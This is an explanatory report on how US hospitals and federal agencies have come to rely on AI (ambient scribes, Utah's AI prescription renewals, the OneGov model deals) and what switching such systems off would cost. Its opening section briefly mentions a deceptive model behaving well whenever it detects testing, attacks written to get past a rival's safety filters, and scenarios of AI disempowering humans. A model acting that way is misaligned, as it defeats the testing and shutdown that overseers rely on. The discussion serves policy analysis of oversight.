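# How fast government agencies and hospitals have come to rely on AI, and what switching it off would cost

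## What it means to switch off an AI system that an institution relies on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Since 2023, government agencies, armed forces and hospitals have built such models into their daily work, using them to draft documents, analyse intelligence and write up patient visits. Most customers do not own the model and reach it over a network, on computers that the supplier or a cloud company runs, so someone else can usually end the service.

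Switching off an AI system means ending its use after it has entered service. The supplier, the user or a government may make that decision. Companies have withdrawn consumer products quickly and with little fuss. It is much less clear whether an institution's AI is harder to withdraw, either because losing it would do more harm or because powerful people would fight to keep it.

### Why anyone would withdraw a working model

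Some dangerous flaws come to light only after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on incident response, gives several reasons. Tests are immature and cannot cover every use of a general-purpose tool, and some failures appear only when a model interacts with other software or hostile users. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Models can also become more dangerous after release, as users connect them to new tools or run them in loops as semi-independent agents.

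A supplier may also switch off a model because of a security breach, even one at another company. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, one company's model leaks onto the internet, and outsiders use it to write attacks that get past a rival's safety filters. The rival cannot fix the flaws fast enough, so it takes its own model down for everyone, including paying customers.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the end of the month (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Suppliers also withdraw systems without a legal order. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model in three days over fabricated answers.

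Shutting a system down is the most drastic measure a supplier can take. O'Brien and colleagues list milder ones: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features and forbidding high-stakes uses. A hospital might barely notice a cap on requests but would notice a shutdown the same morning.

People who worry about severe AI accidents care about whether an AI system can be switched off because earlier safeguards can fail. Part of their worry is the "first critical try", a phrase that *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses for the first moment, if one ever comes, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Nobody could learn from a failure at that point. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers that researchers can still learn a lot beforehand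 from experiments and trial and error. But trial and error only works if someone can end a trial that goes wrong, so a usable switch-off matters on Christiano's view as well. Experts' estimates of how likely such a loss of control is vary widely, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

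In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the political version of the argument, that governments should keep the option of restraining AI even if they see no need to use it today. The paper lists fifteen developments that could take the option away, including society's dependence on AI, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. The proposed restraint falls mainly on training new models and would ideally leave existing ones running, which limits the disruption. Dependence therefore matters most when the dangerous model is one that people already use.

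To estimate how often harmful AI systems are stopped in practice, Perez had language models from two rival laboratories code some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, the system was not stopped. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational and economic harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems. The 80% is a rough figure because language models did the coding and the database includes only reported incidents.

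An institution may have the authority and the technical means to switch off an AI system and still not do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, describes organisations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because they have no workable alternative.

### Access, use and reliance

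Figures on AI adoption often combine access, use and reliance. An institution has access to a tool when its staff can open it, and uses the tool when they do. It relies on the tool when work would stop, slow badly or get worse without it.

Fable 5 is an example of switching off access to a model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Yet the consultancy Forrester, in *Total Recall*, thought the damage to businesses was probably slight because most had not yet built the model into any product or service. Forrester made that judgement while the models were still offline and had no measurements to support it, but three days gave businesses very little time to come to rely on Fable 5.

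Italy's abrupt ban on ChatGPT in 2023 took away a tool that more experienced software developers had used without relying on it much. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares coding activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and reports that the ban had no systematic effect on these developers' overall output, though their output on routine work such as fixing bugs fell slightly.

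Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of language models to go without them for four working days. One of them, a South Korean engineering student, had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that it was possible. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They had often underestimated how long the work would take unaided. Ten people, six of them students, cannot represent a ministry, but the underestimates suggest that people who use a tool every day may be poor judges of what an institution would lose without it.

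An institution comes to rely on an AI system by embedding it, which means building it into routine work, software, contracts and staffing rather than only giving staff access to it. Staffing matters most, because an office that has laid people off in favor of the tool no longer has anyone to take the work back.

### Supplier swap and full withdrawal

After an AI system is switched off, the institution can replace one company's model with another's and keep the AI function running (a supplier swap). Otherwise the function stops, and people or older software must do the work (a full withdrawal).

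How much disruption a shutdown causes depends mostly on whether the institution can switch to another model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it left its other models running, so customers could return to an earlier Claude model the same evening. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues regularly switched from ChatGPT to its competitor Grok for a second opinion, which took less effort than asking a colleague. Institutions take longer to switch because someone has to test the new model, clear it for sensitive data and rewrite the instructions that worked on the old one, but AI is still doing the work afterwards.

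A swap to a competitor's model also works only if the problem is confined to one company's model. If a severe accident exposes a flaw that every frontier model shares, or leads a government to decide that none of them is safe for the task, the only option left is a full withdrawal.

### What a switch-off costs

Switch-off cost has three parts: what the institution loses while no substitute works, the one-off cost of moving to a substitute, and any lasting loss of quality or capacity. As a sum:

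**Switch-off cost = (daily loss × days until a substitute works) + migration cost + lasting loss**

The two examples below use invented round numbers and describe no real agency.

Suppose an agency gives 1,000 office staff a chatbot that saves each of them $10 worth of time a day, or $10,000 a day in total. If the supplier withdraws it and the agency needs five working days to turn on a competitor's, the interim loss is $50,000. Setting up accounts costs another $20,000, which brings the total to $70,000. If the agency instead gives up chatbots altogether, staff return to their older software at once, so there is no interim loss. But they work more slowly from then on, which costs the agency $4 million over the next 400 working days.

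Suppose a benefits office has cut 100 posts because an AI tool processes claims, doing work worth $50,000 a day. Switching to another supplier takes 20 working days, because the office must test the new model on real cases, and costs $500,000 in technical work. Withdrawing AI entirely means hiring and training 100 people, which takes 180 working days and costs $1 million. The new staff then do a tenth less work than the tool did, a loss of $5,000 a day for the next 400 working days.

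| Invented example | Loss before a substitute works | Migration | Lasting loss (400 days) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, supplier swap | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Chatbot, full withdrawal | $0 | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Claims tool, supplier swap | $1 million | $500,000 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Claims tool, full withdrawal | $9 million | $1 million | $2 million | $12 million |

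The total excludes the wages of the 100 new staff, which the office would have to pay every year. Three quarters of the cost of giving up the claims tool, $9 million, comes from the 180 days in which nobody does the work. If the office had kept enough trained people to handle half the claims from the first day, that part would have been $4.5 million. The $4 million cost of giving up the chatbot is spread over a thousand people, who each lose a few minutes a day but still get their work done.

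The Italian ban offers a rough check on the first and last terms, the daily loss and the number of days. In the earliest estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered, partly because many people got round the ban. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* shows a much smaller effect for experienced developers, so the 50% is best read as an upper figure. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports a 15.2% fall among novices, who had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, and no significant change among intermediate and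 advanced users. These studies cover individual programmers and an early chatbot, at a time when hardly any employer had reorganised its staffing around one.

The lasting loss of skill is the hardest effect of a switch-off to measure. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who hand a skill over to AI, and finds that the skill does not recover in step with the AI's removal. Doing a fifth of tasks without AI, the equivalent of one day in a working week, preserved 92% more capability than the baseline when the AI was highly capable. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet observed an institution go from adopting AI to working without it again. They still give a reason to expect that switching off a tool does more harm the longer it has been in place.

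### Political protection

A switch-off that would cause large losses can still go ahead unless someone objects and has the standing to be heard. Political protection is the power and readiness of those who would lose out to delay the switch-off, win exemptions from it or reverse it. In the invented example, the benefits office would have plenty of political protection, because claimants who go unpaid for months call their representatives. A thousand officials who each lose a few minutes a day probably would not object.

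Missed deadlines, exemptions and reversals would all count as evidence, but each can mislead. A missed deadline may show that users with influence won more time, or only that the engineering was hard. Exemptions are stronger evidence, particularly when users ask for them after the order arrives. When a supplier has decided in advance to spare emergency services from a cut, as in another of the scenarios by O'Brien and colleagues, the exemption is ordinary prudence. A reversal counts if pressure from users caused it. The return of Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 is a doubtful example because it came after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards.

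The last kind is a rule that forbids the supplier from withdrawing a system. A presidential national security memorandum of June 2026, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, requires US security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. The rule leaves the government free to switch the system off itself.

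### Two opposing expectations

AI systems may be harder to switch off for institutions than for consumers, because vital services depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the problem would worsen as more users adopted the models and used them for more sensitive work, and warned that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. They noted that Tay and Galactica were taken down quickly, before anyone had built much on them. If this view is right, each further year of use increases both the harm a shutdown would do and the number of influential people it would affect.

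One could instead expect switching off AI to be easier for institutions than for individuals. Managers can order thousands of people to stop with one memo, whereas individuals looked for ways around the Italian ban. Large buyers can keep spare suppliers under contract. Hospitals and armies also have procedures for working when equipment fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which raises concerns about dependence, accepts that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions reduce the harm from an interruption.

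Much of the disagreement is about whether the spare supplier and the fallback procedure will work when the system is switched off, which the cost formula represents as the number of days until a substitute works. A higher cost also doesn't necessarily mean more resistance. A hospital might lose a great deal and comply within the hour, while a department with little at stake might fight the order for a year. The main direct test so far is the US government's February 2026 order to stop using Claude, which civilian agencies began to carry out within days and which gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out.

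## Hospitals adopt AI note-taking, 2023 to 2026

Ambient scribes have spread further in American hospitals than any other AI tool. They record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note from it. Much of the demand came from clinicians tired of typing up visits. What a hospital would lose by switching its scribe off depends on how many of its clinicians use it and whether the hospital has kept the people who used to do the work.

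### How an ambient scribe works

A visit with an AI scribe usually begins with consent. In consultations that Cresswell, Rose and colleagues observed in the English Midlands, the clinician greeted the patient, asked permission to record and started the software on a desktop computer or a phone (*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, 2026). A medical practice in Texas asks each patient to choose yes or no and does not record those who choose no, according to *Beyond AI Scribes* (2026), an opinion piece by Akula, a hospital data architect. Digital Health News reports in *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) that clinicians in England do not need explicit consent when the recording serves the patient's own care, but they must be open about it.

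During the visit, the clinician mostly talks instead of typing. Some have to change how they talk, because the software can only pick up reasoning they say aloud. Afterwards, one program transcribes the recording and identifies who said what. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note with the usual headings, such as history of the illness, examination and plan.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used a phone app from Epic, the company that supplies its electronic health record (the software that holds patient notes, orders and results). The app sent a transcript to Microsoft's cloud, and a draft note came back within minutes (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). The clinician then corrected the draft inside the patient's record. If an AI scribe isn't connected to the record, the clinician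 has to copy and paste the text, which can introduce errors or put the note in the wrong patient's file.

The clinician reads, corrects and signs the note, and remains responsible for it. Because the clinician was in the room, they can still write the note if the draft never arrives.

Several companies may contribute to a single note. When Epic was developing its own scribe, a spokesperson told Digital Health News (*Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*, 2025) that Epic would make the recording and write the final note. Microsoft would transcribe the speech, separate the speakers and supply parts of the text. Specialist scribe companies also have suppliers. Abridge, one of the largest, is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a language model for clinical conversations (Abridge, 2026). A hospital could therefore lose its scribe because of a decision by a company it has no contract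 with.

Scribes also affect what hospitals earn. American insurers pay more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the billing code. Many scribes suggest codes, which the clinician or a billing department checks. McLeod Health, a community system with seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, tested a scribe made by Suki. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, Frost (2026) reports that the share of returning patients' visits billed at the second-highest level rose from 60.9% to 64.7% among 23 clinicians. Frost estimates that the change in coding alone was worth $379 per clinician per month. The figure is uncertain because the pilot had no control group and counted only clinicians who used the tool regularly. If it is roughly right, a hospital's finance department would have its own reason to oppose switching scribes off.

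### From small pilots to most Epic hospitals

AI scribes were still mostly in small trials in 2023 and 2024. Most published studies of scribes connected to the health record covered fewer than 200 users, according to Wright and colleagues. Vanderbilt's pilot started with 10 clinicians in March 2024 and grew to about 90 over eight months. McLeod was more cautious and first staged 15 patient visits with hospital staff as the patients. It had competing suppliers record the visits and asked 25 evaluators to rank the notes without knowing which company had produced them. It then chose a product for a 90-day pilot, which began in October 2024.

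The Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation* describes an early survey of 43 health systems with a total of 856 hospitals. Every system that responded was already using ambient AI in some form, so the survey could not show which kinds of hospital were slower to adopt it.

Graetz and a co-author at Emory University measured adoption in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (*American Journal of Managed Care*, 2026). Of 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, they identified 2,784 that used Epic. Epic's online marketplace listed 12 ambient scribes in June 2025, and Epic told the researchers which of its customers had installed or were installing at least one. By that measure, 1,744 of the Epic hospitals, or 62.6%, had adopted a scribe.

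Those 1,744 hospitals are about 27% of the sample. The study did not look for scribes in hospitals with other record systems, so the national share in mid-2025 was probably higher than 27%, but the 62.6% figure does not describe American hospitals in general.

For-profit hospitals had the lowest adoption rate, at 28.8% after adjusting for size, region and other characteristics, compared with 45.0% for government hospitals and 70.2% for nonprofits. Adoption was also lower outside metropolitan areas (54.3% against 64.7%), in the Midwest and among hospitals with the weakest finances. Hospitals with more patients per member of staff were more likely to have an AI scribe. This suggests that the busiest hospitals would be among the most likely to face extra typing if the scribes were switched off, and would find it hardest to absorb.

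Three products, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of the installations. If a supplier withdrew one of them, hundreds of hospitals could be looking for a replacement in the same week.

### Why an adopting hospital may have few users

Graetz's study counted a hospital as an adopter if the health system that owned it had an AI scribe or was installing one, so a small hospital could count even if none of its own clinicians had access yet. Clinicians who have access often don't use the tool or stop using it.

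At Vanderbilt, many clinicians with access to the AI scribe did not use it in the first months. The hospital gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on January 15, 2025. By the end of that day, 233 had used it, including those who had started before the launch. By March 31 the total was 1,223, about half of those with access, and growth was levelling off. In the last week of March, clinicians used the scribe for 20.1% of visit notes in the clinics and emergency department, up from 4.2% in the week before the launch.

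Vanderbilt's staff visited clinics to ask why some clinicians were not using the AI scribe. Some had Android phones, which the scribe did not support, and others did not know they had access. Some already wrote notes by copying the previous visit's text and editing it, which the scribe could not do. Complaints from those who tried the scribe and gave up included errors, long-winded drafts and notes that took longer to fix than to write.

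Clinicians who kept using the AI scribe were often very attached to it. In Vanderbilt's survey of users, 67.0% said they would be very disappointed to lose it and another 23.9% somewhat disappointed. Only 209 of the 947 people invited replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. Still, a tool that writes a fifth of a hospital's notes can have several hundred strong supporters there.

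Vanderbilt also covered about 40% of the AI scribe's cost by ending contracts with remote human scribes and relying less on in-person ones. If it withdrew AI note-taking altogether, some clinicians would therefore have less help than before they got the AI scribe, unless the hospital hired human scribes again. McLeod offered its AI scribe only to clinicians who had no human scribe, so it kept its existing arrangements.

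McLeod's reported adoption rate of 81% is not directly comparable with Vanderbilt's 20.1%, because it covers only the 250 clinicians whom McLeod set up on the software after January 2025, out of more than 1,200 in the system. That comes to about 200 users, or roughly a sixth of its clinicians. In the earlier pilot, McLeod defined adoption as still producing notes five to eight weeks after starting, which does not measure how many visits each person used the scribe for.

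*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cleveland Clinic required training before giving clinicians access to its AI scribe, and that 4,826 of 6,130 eligible clinicians had used it at least once. A year after the rollout, established users, meaning those with at least 50 uses, were using it in 70% of eligible visits. That figure leaves out clinicians who tried the tool and quit, and employees of the supplier, Ambience Healthcare, co-wrote the paper. Even so, the clinic had recorded more than 3.5 million visits, far more than a trial would involve.

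Cleveland Clinic also had to switch 188 clinicians from other products when it chose Ambience after testing several companies' scribes. It moved them first to keep the interruption short, and 165 went on to use the new scribe. This was about the easiest swap a hospital could face, because few clinicians had to change and the replacement was ready.

Surveys of health systems show higher use of AI note-taking than surveys of doctors, much as access to the tools exceeds use of them. In a 2026 poll of executives at 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights, 68% of the systems used AI for clinical notes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). Akula reports that among more than 3,100 physicians surveyed by Doximity, a network for doctors, the share using voice-based documentation rose from 20% to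 29% in under a year. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey put the figure at 81%, according to Garewal's *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (2026), but it covers physicians' use of AI of any kind. The Doximity figure is the best guide to how many doctors would notice the loss of an AI scribe.

### Epic builds a scribe into the record

Until 2026, hospitals that used Epic got their AI scribes from other companies. In February 2026 Epic released its own, called AI Charting, which drafts the note and prepares orders from what the clinician and patient said. It is one of Epic's AI tools, which are grouped as Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. More than 200 healthcare organisations use Penny to automate billing codes for clinicians' services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.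 Epic says that 85% of its customers use generative AI from at least one of the three groups, though this could include customers that use a single feature in a single department.

Epic kept expanding its range of AI tools over the summer. In July, Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida began using Epic's ambient tool for nurses on its wards (Pennic, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*, 2026). In August, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use an Epic tool for office visits that draws information from the patient's record (Hughes, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, 2026).

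Losing an outside scribe would be less disruptive for a hospital that already uses Epic's record system, because it could turn on Epic's own scribe without connecting a new supplier to its patient data. Digital Health Insights' *Epic shakes up the AI ambient listening market with integrated option* (2026) predicted that the new tool would threaten Microsoft, Abridge and their competitors. DistilINFO, a health-technology news site, reported that some hospital technology leaders said contracts with their current scribe suppliers prevented them from switching voluntarily anytime soon.

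A hospital that adopts Epic's scribe can replace the note-taking, because Epic still allows outside scribes. But if clinicians also rely on Epic's tool for orders, chart summaries and billing, a replacement that only writes notes won't cover those tasks. Replacing Epic itself is hardly practical in an emergency. The University of Texas at Austin planned to start using Epic in its clinics in April 2026 but not for inpatients until 2030.

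A hospital that switched from Microsoft's scribe to Epic's could still depend on Microsoft. Epic uses Microsoft's technology and runs a variety of language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the fault were in a part that both products share, switching would not help.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 medical centres for former members of the armed forces, has spread its risk more widely by using more than one supplier. In September 2026 Abridge announced that it had won a place on a contract worth up to $775.72 million over five years, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*. All the suppliers on the contract share that maximum, and each medical centre or region can place its own orders. Abridge already worked in more than 75 of the medical centres, on both the department's old record system and the new one from Oracle.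 A centre that lost its scribe could order one from another supplier on the contract without negotiating from scratch, but it would still have to install the replacement and train staff to use it.

### England's NHS tries to stop unapproved scribes

In England, many clinicians started using AI scribes before their employers had approved any. Cresswell and colleagues report that suppliers marketed directly to clinicians and sometimes offered the software free. They also found clinicians copying text into patient records from scribes that were not connected to the record system. NHS England, which oversees the health service there, published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025.

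Two months later, NHS England told hospitals and general practices to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards (HSJ, *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects*). In its letter, it acknowledged that clinicians were still widely using such products (Healthcare Management, *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*). Liability for an unapproved scribe would fall on the organisation or the individual clinician who used it, according to a summary by SSLMCs, a group representing general practitioners.

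The letter amounted to an order to switch off some AI tools in a national health service, while leaving approved competitors available. No good figures exist on how many people obeyed. Cresswell and colleagues describe widespread informal use around the time of a pilot that ran from May to September 2025, but they do not separate the weeks before the letter from those after it. The episode suggests that one memo may not be enough to stop AI use in an institution, because managers can close accounts they opened for staff but may not know about an app on a doctor's own phone.

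NHS England has since made approved scribes easier to obtain. It set up a registry of suppliers that certify their own compliance and made hospitals responsible for further checks. It also relaxed its position on medical-device rules. In June 2025 it had said any scribe that summarised a consultation needed at least the lowest class of medical-device status. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), it told hospital leaders that the medicines regulator had decided in July 2026 that some products which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products that support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices.

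The same letter offered national help with adoption, starting in outpatient clinics, and told hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the patient record. Cresswell and colleagues found that stand-alone tools were easier to introduce but offered fewer long-term benefits. Stand-alone tools should also be easier to drop, since nothing else depends on them. NHS policy therefore favours scribes that are likely to be more useful and harder to remove, though NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks buyers to make sure they can move their data to another system.

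That advice will matter in the Midlands, where NHS England chose Heidi as its only scribe supplier in July 2026, according to Robinson's *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (2026). The health service is building scribes into its work before it knows how much it gains from them. In November, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, from Health Innovation West Midlands, an NHS innovation body in the same region, still described their effects on cost and safety as "not well understood".

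### AI that prescribes in Utah

A clinician who uses an AI scribe has already seen the patient and can write the notes if the scribe is switched off. Utah is testing systems that do more of the clinician's job. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to let AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It was the first programme of its kind approved by a US state, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has prescribed it before.

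Doctors tried to stop the programme within months. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, the law firm Hooper Lundy writes in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still running on May 6, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), considered the narrower change of requiring the AI to have access to a patient's health record.

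Patients' dependence on the pilot probably does not explain its survival, since it had been running for only four months. The officials who decided whether to suspend it had also approved it, and they wanted the experiment to continue. A new medical AI can have political protection from its sponsors before it has many users. However, the agreement took effect in late 2025 and lasts only 12 months (Drug Topics, 2026), so the state will have to make a new decision if it wants to continue the programme.

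In October Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service costs patients from $4.99 a month and chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

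A switch-off would be simple during the first stage, because a physician already reviews every case. By the last stage, most patients will never have had a physician review their case, and the service could have far more patients than its few reviewers could treat. A gap in acne treatment would usually do little harm, but a patient who relied on AI to renew a diabetes drug would need to find a doctor before the current supply ran out.

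## Civilian agencies get AI almost free, 2023 to early 2026

US civilian agencies got frontier models for a dollar or less, which put AI within reach of a very large number of officials in under a year. But most of the AI projects the agencies disclosed for 2025 were still trials or plans. The agencies also gave up little to get the models, whereas hospitals pay full price for AI scribes, and Vanderbilt gave up human note-takers to cover part of the cost.

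Some agencies had already built their own chatbots but still depended on outside companies for the models inside them. *AI in Action*, a federal summary of agencies' AI projects in 2024, reports that agencies developed about half of those projects in-house. Thousands of State Department employees use a chatbot called StateChat to summarise, draft and translate documents. It runs on Palantir software and draws on several companies' models, which made it easier for the department to remove Claude in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. NASA used Claude for a pilot chatbot at its Goddard Space Flight Center and planned another for its Langley Research Center. It is unclear whether either had a second model to fall back on.

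### How a government-wide deal works

American agencies have traditionally negotiated many of their software contracts separately. In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, launched OneGov to negotiate for the whole government as a single customer. Twenty companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, had reached agreements by May 2026, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026).

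On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products whose basic terms GSA has already agreed with the supplier. Agencies can order from it without writing a contract from scratch.

AI systems also need security approval. A government-wide programme called FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services, and the agency must also give its own authorisation to operate the system. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes why both steps suit AI badly. Companies must submit most of their FedRAMP evidence at the start, and an agency's authorisation depends on an assessment made on one date. AI companies change their products every few months, and a major change usually means another assessment.

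FedRAMP gave chatbots priority to speed up their approval, and expected to finish the first three approvals, at its lowest security level, in January 2026, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). Suppliers could also reach agencies through a company the agencies already used. Anthropic offered Claude through Palantir, Amazon and Google while it sought its own FedRAMP approval.

These checks also affect how quickly an agency can replace a model. If a competitor's product already has approval, the agency may only need to open accounts. Otherwise, staff could wait months for a substitute, even though the supplier could have provided it the same day.

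GSA negotiates the price of a OneGov deal, and each agency then decides whether to order. The deal therefore makes a tool available to millions of people without giving any of them an account.

### Three deals in sixteen days

GSA announced its first three deals for frontier models in August 2025.

| Product | Announced | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6 | $1 per agency | One year, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models |
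| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | August 12 | $1 per agency | Up to one year, open to the executive, Congress and the courts |
| Gemini for Government | August 21 | $0.47 per agency | Valid through 2026 |

GSA announced that Claude would cost $1 per agency, so a department with 100,000 staff would pay the same as an office of fifty. Congress and the courts could get the same terms but had to order through their own contracting arrangements. According to GSA, Anthropic also promised technical help to fit Claude into agencies' work, and OpenAI offered training.

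Google's package was the broadest. According to GSA, it included search across an agency's documents, image and video generation, ready-made AI agents, and tools for employees to build their own. An agent built into an office's routine takes more work to replace than a chatbot, because someone has to rebuild it on the new supplier's system.

The companies explained the prices in terms of public service. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that agencies should not have to choose between capability and affordability. The companies also had an obvious commercial motive. A year of nearly free use would let officials get used to a product and find work for it before the agency had to decide whether to pay. GSA later described paid access as the natural next stage once agencies had made AI part of their regular operations, and in 2026 OpenAI moved to charging by use, at a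 50% discount. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount.

GSA wanted faster adoption and lower prices, and its *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* credits the programme with both. By August 2026, GSA's estimate of the savings had passed $1.6 billion, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026). Those totals cover all the software in the programme, not only AI. They are also a poor guide to how much money agencies have left in their budgets, since a discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid the higher price.

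The low prices also make a switch-off easier. An agency could afford to keep three competing models at once, so it had less reason to commit to one, and it had little money tied up in any of them.

### One website, several models

GSA launched USAi on August 14, 2025 to let agencies try models before buying them. Employees use a single secure website to chat, write code and summarise documents. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and GSA decides which ones to offer, according to FedScoop. Agencies pay nothing and get dashboards that show how their staff use the tools (GSA). GSA is also working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to develop better ways to test the models (GSA).

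USAi is close to ideal for switching suppliers. If one company's model becomes unavailable, employees can choose another on the same site, with no new contract or login. This wouldn't help if GSA had to close USAi itself.

USAi appealed partly because it could reach staff without waiting for each agency's technology managers. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* welcomed the chance to "bypass all these CIOs" (chief information officers). Employees get AI sooner this way, but a CIO who had no part in introducing a tool may not know which offices depend on it when it needs replacing.

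So far USAi has been a small part of federal AI use. Government Executive reported in May 2026 that several thousand employees had used it since its launch nine months earlier.

### Millions have access, but fewer use the tools

At a conference in May 2026, GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, making it available to about 3.4 million people. The government had no such deals ten months earlier. The departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State were among the buyers.

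The 3.4 million figure is uncertain. MeriTalk's *GSA's OneGov Initiative Saved $1.1B in First Year* reports that a GSA spokesperson gave nearly the same number for all users of OneGov, which also sells ordinary office software. The figure is also well above the number of civilians who work for the federal government, so it probably includes military staff or counts some people more than once. Even if it is right, it counts everyone who could use AI, whether or not they did. FedScoop could not establish how many agencies had accepted the $1 offer for Claude.

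According to Eric Ueland of the White House budget office, more than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Good figures on use are rarer. The best comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, said in September 2026 that more than 70% of its staff actively used at least one language model (Jamison 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). Almost all OPM staff work in offices, so the agency's rate is probably higher than that of one that mostly employs park rangers or prison guards. Starr did not define active use, which could mean once a day or once a month.

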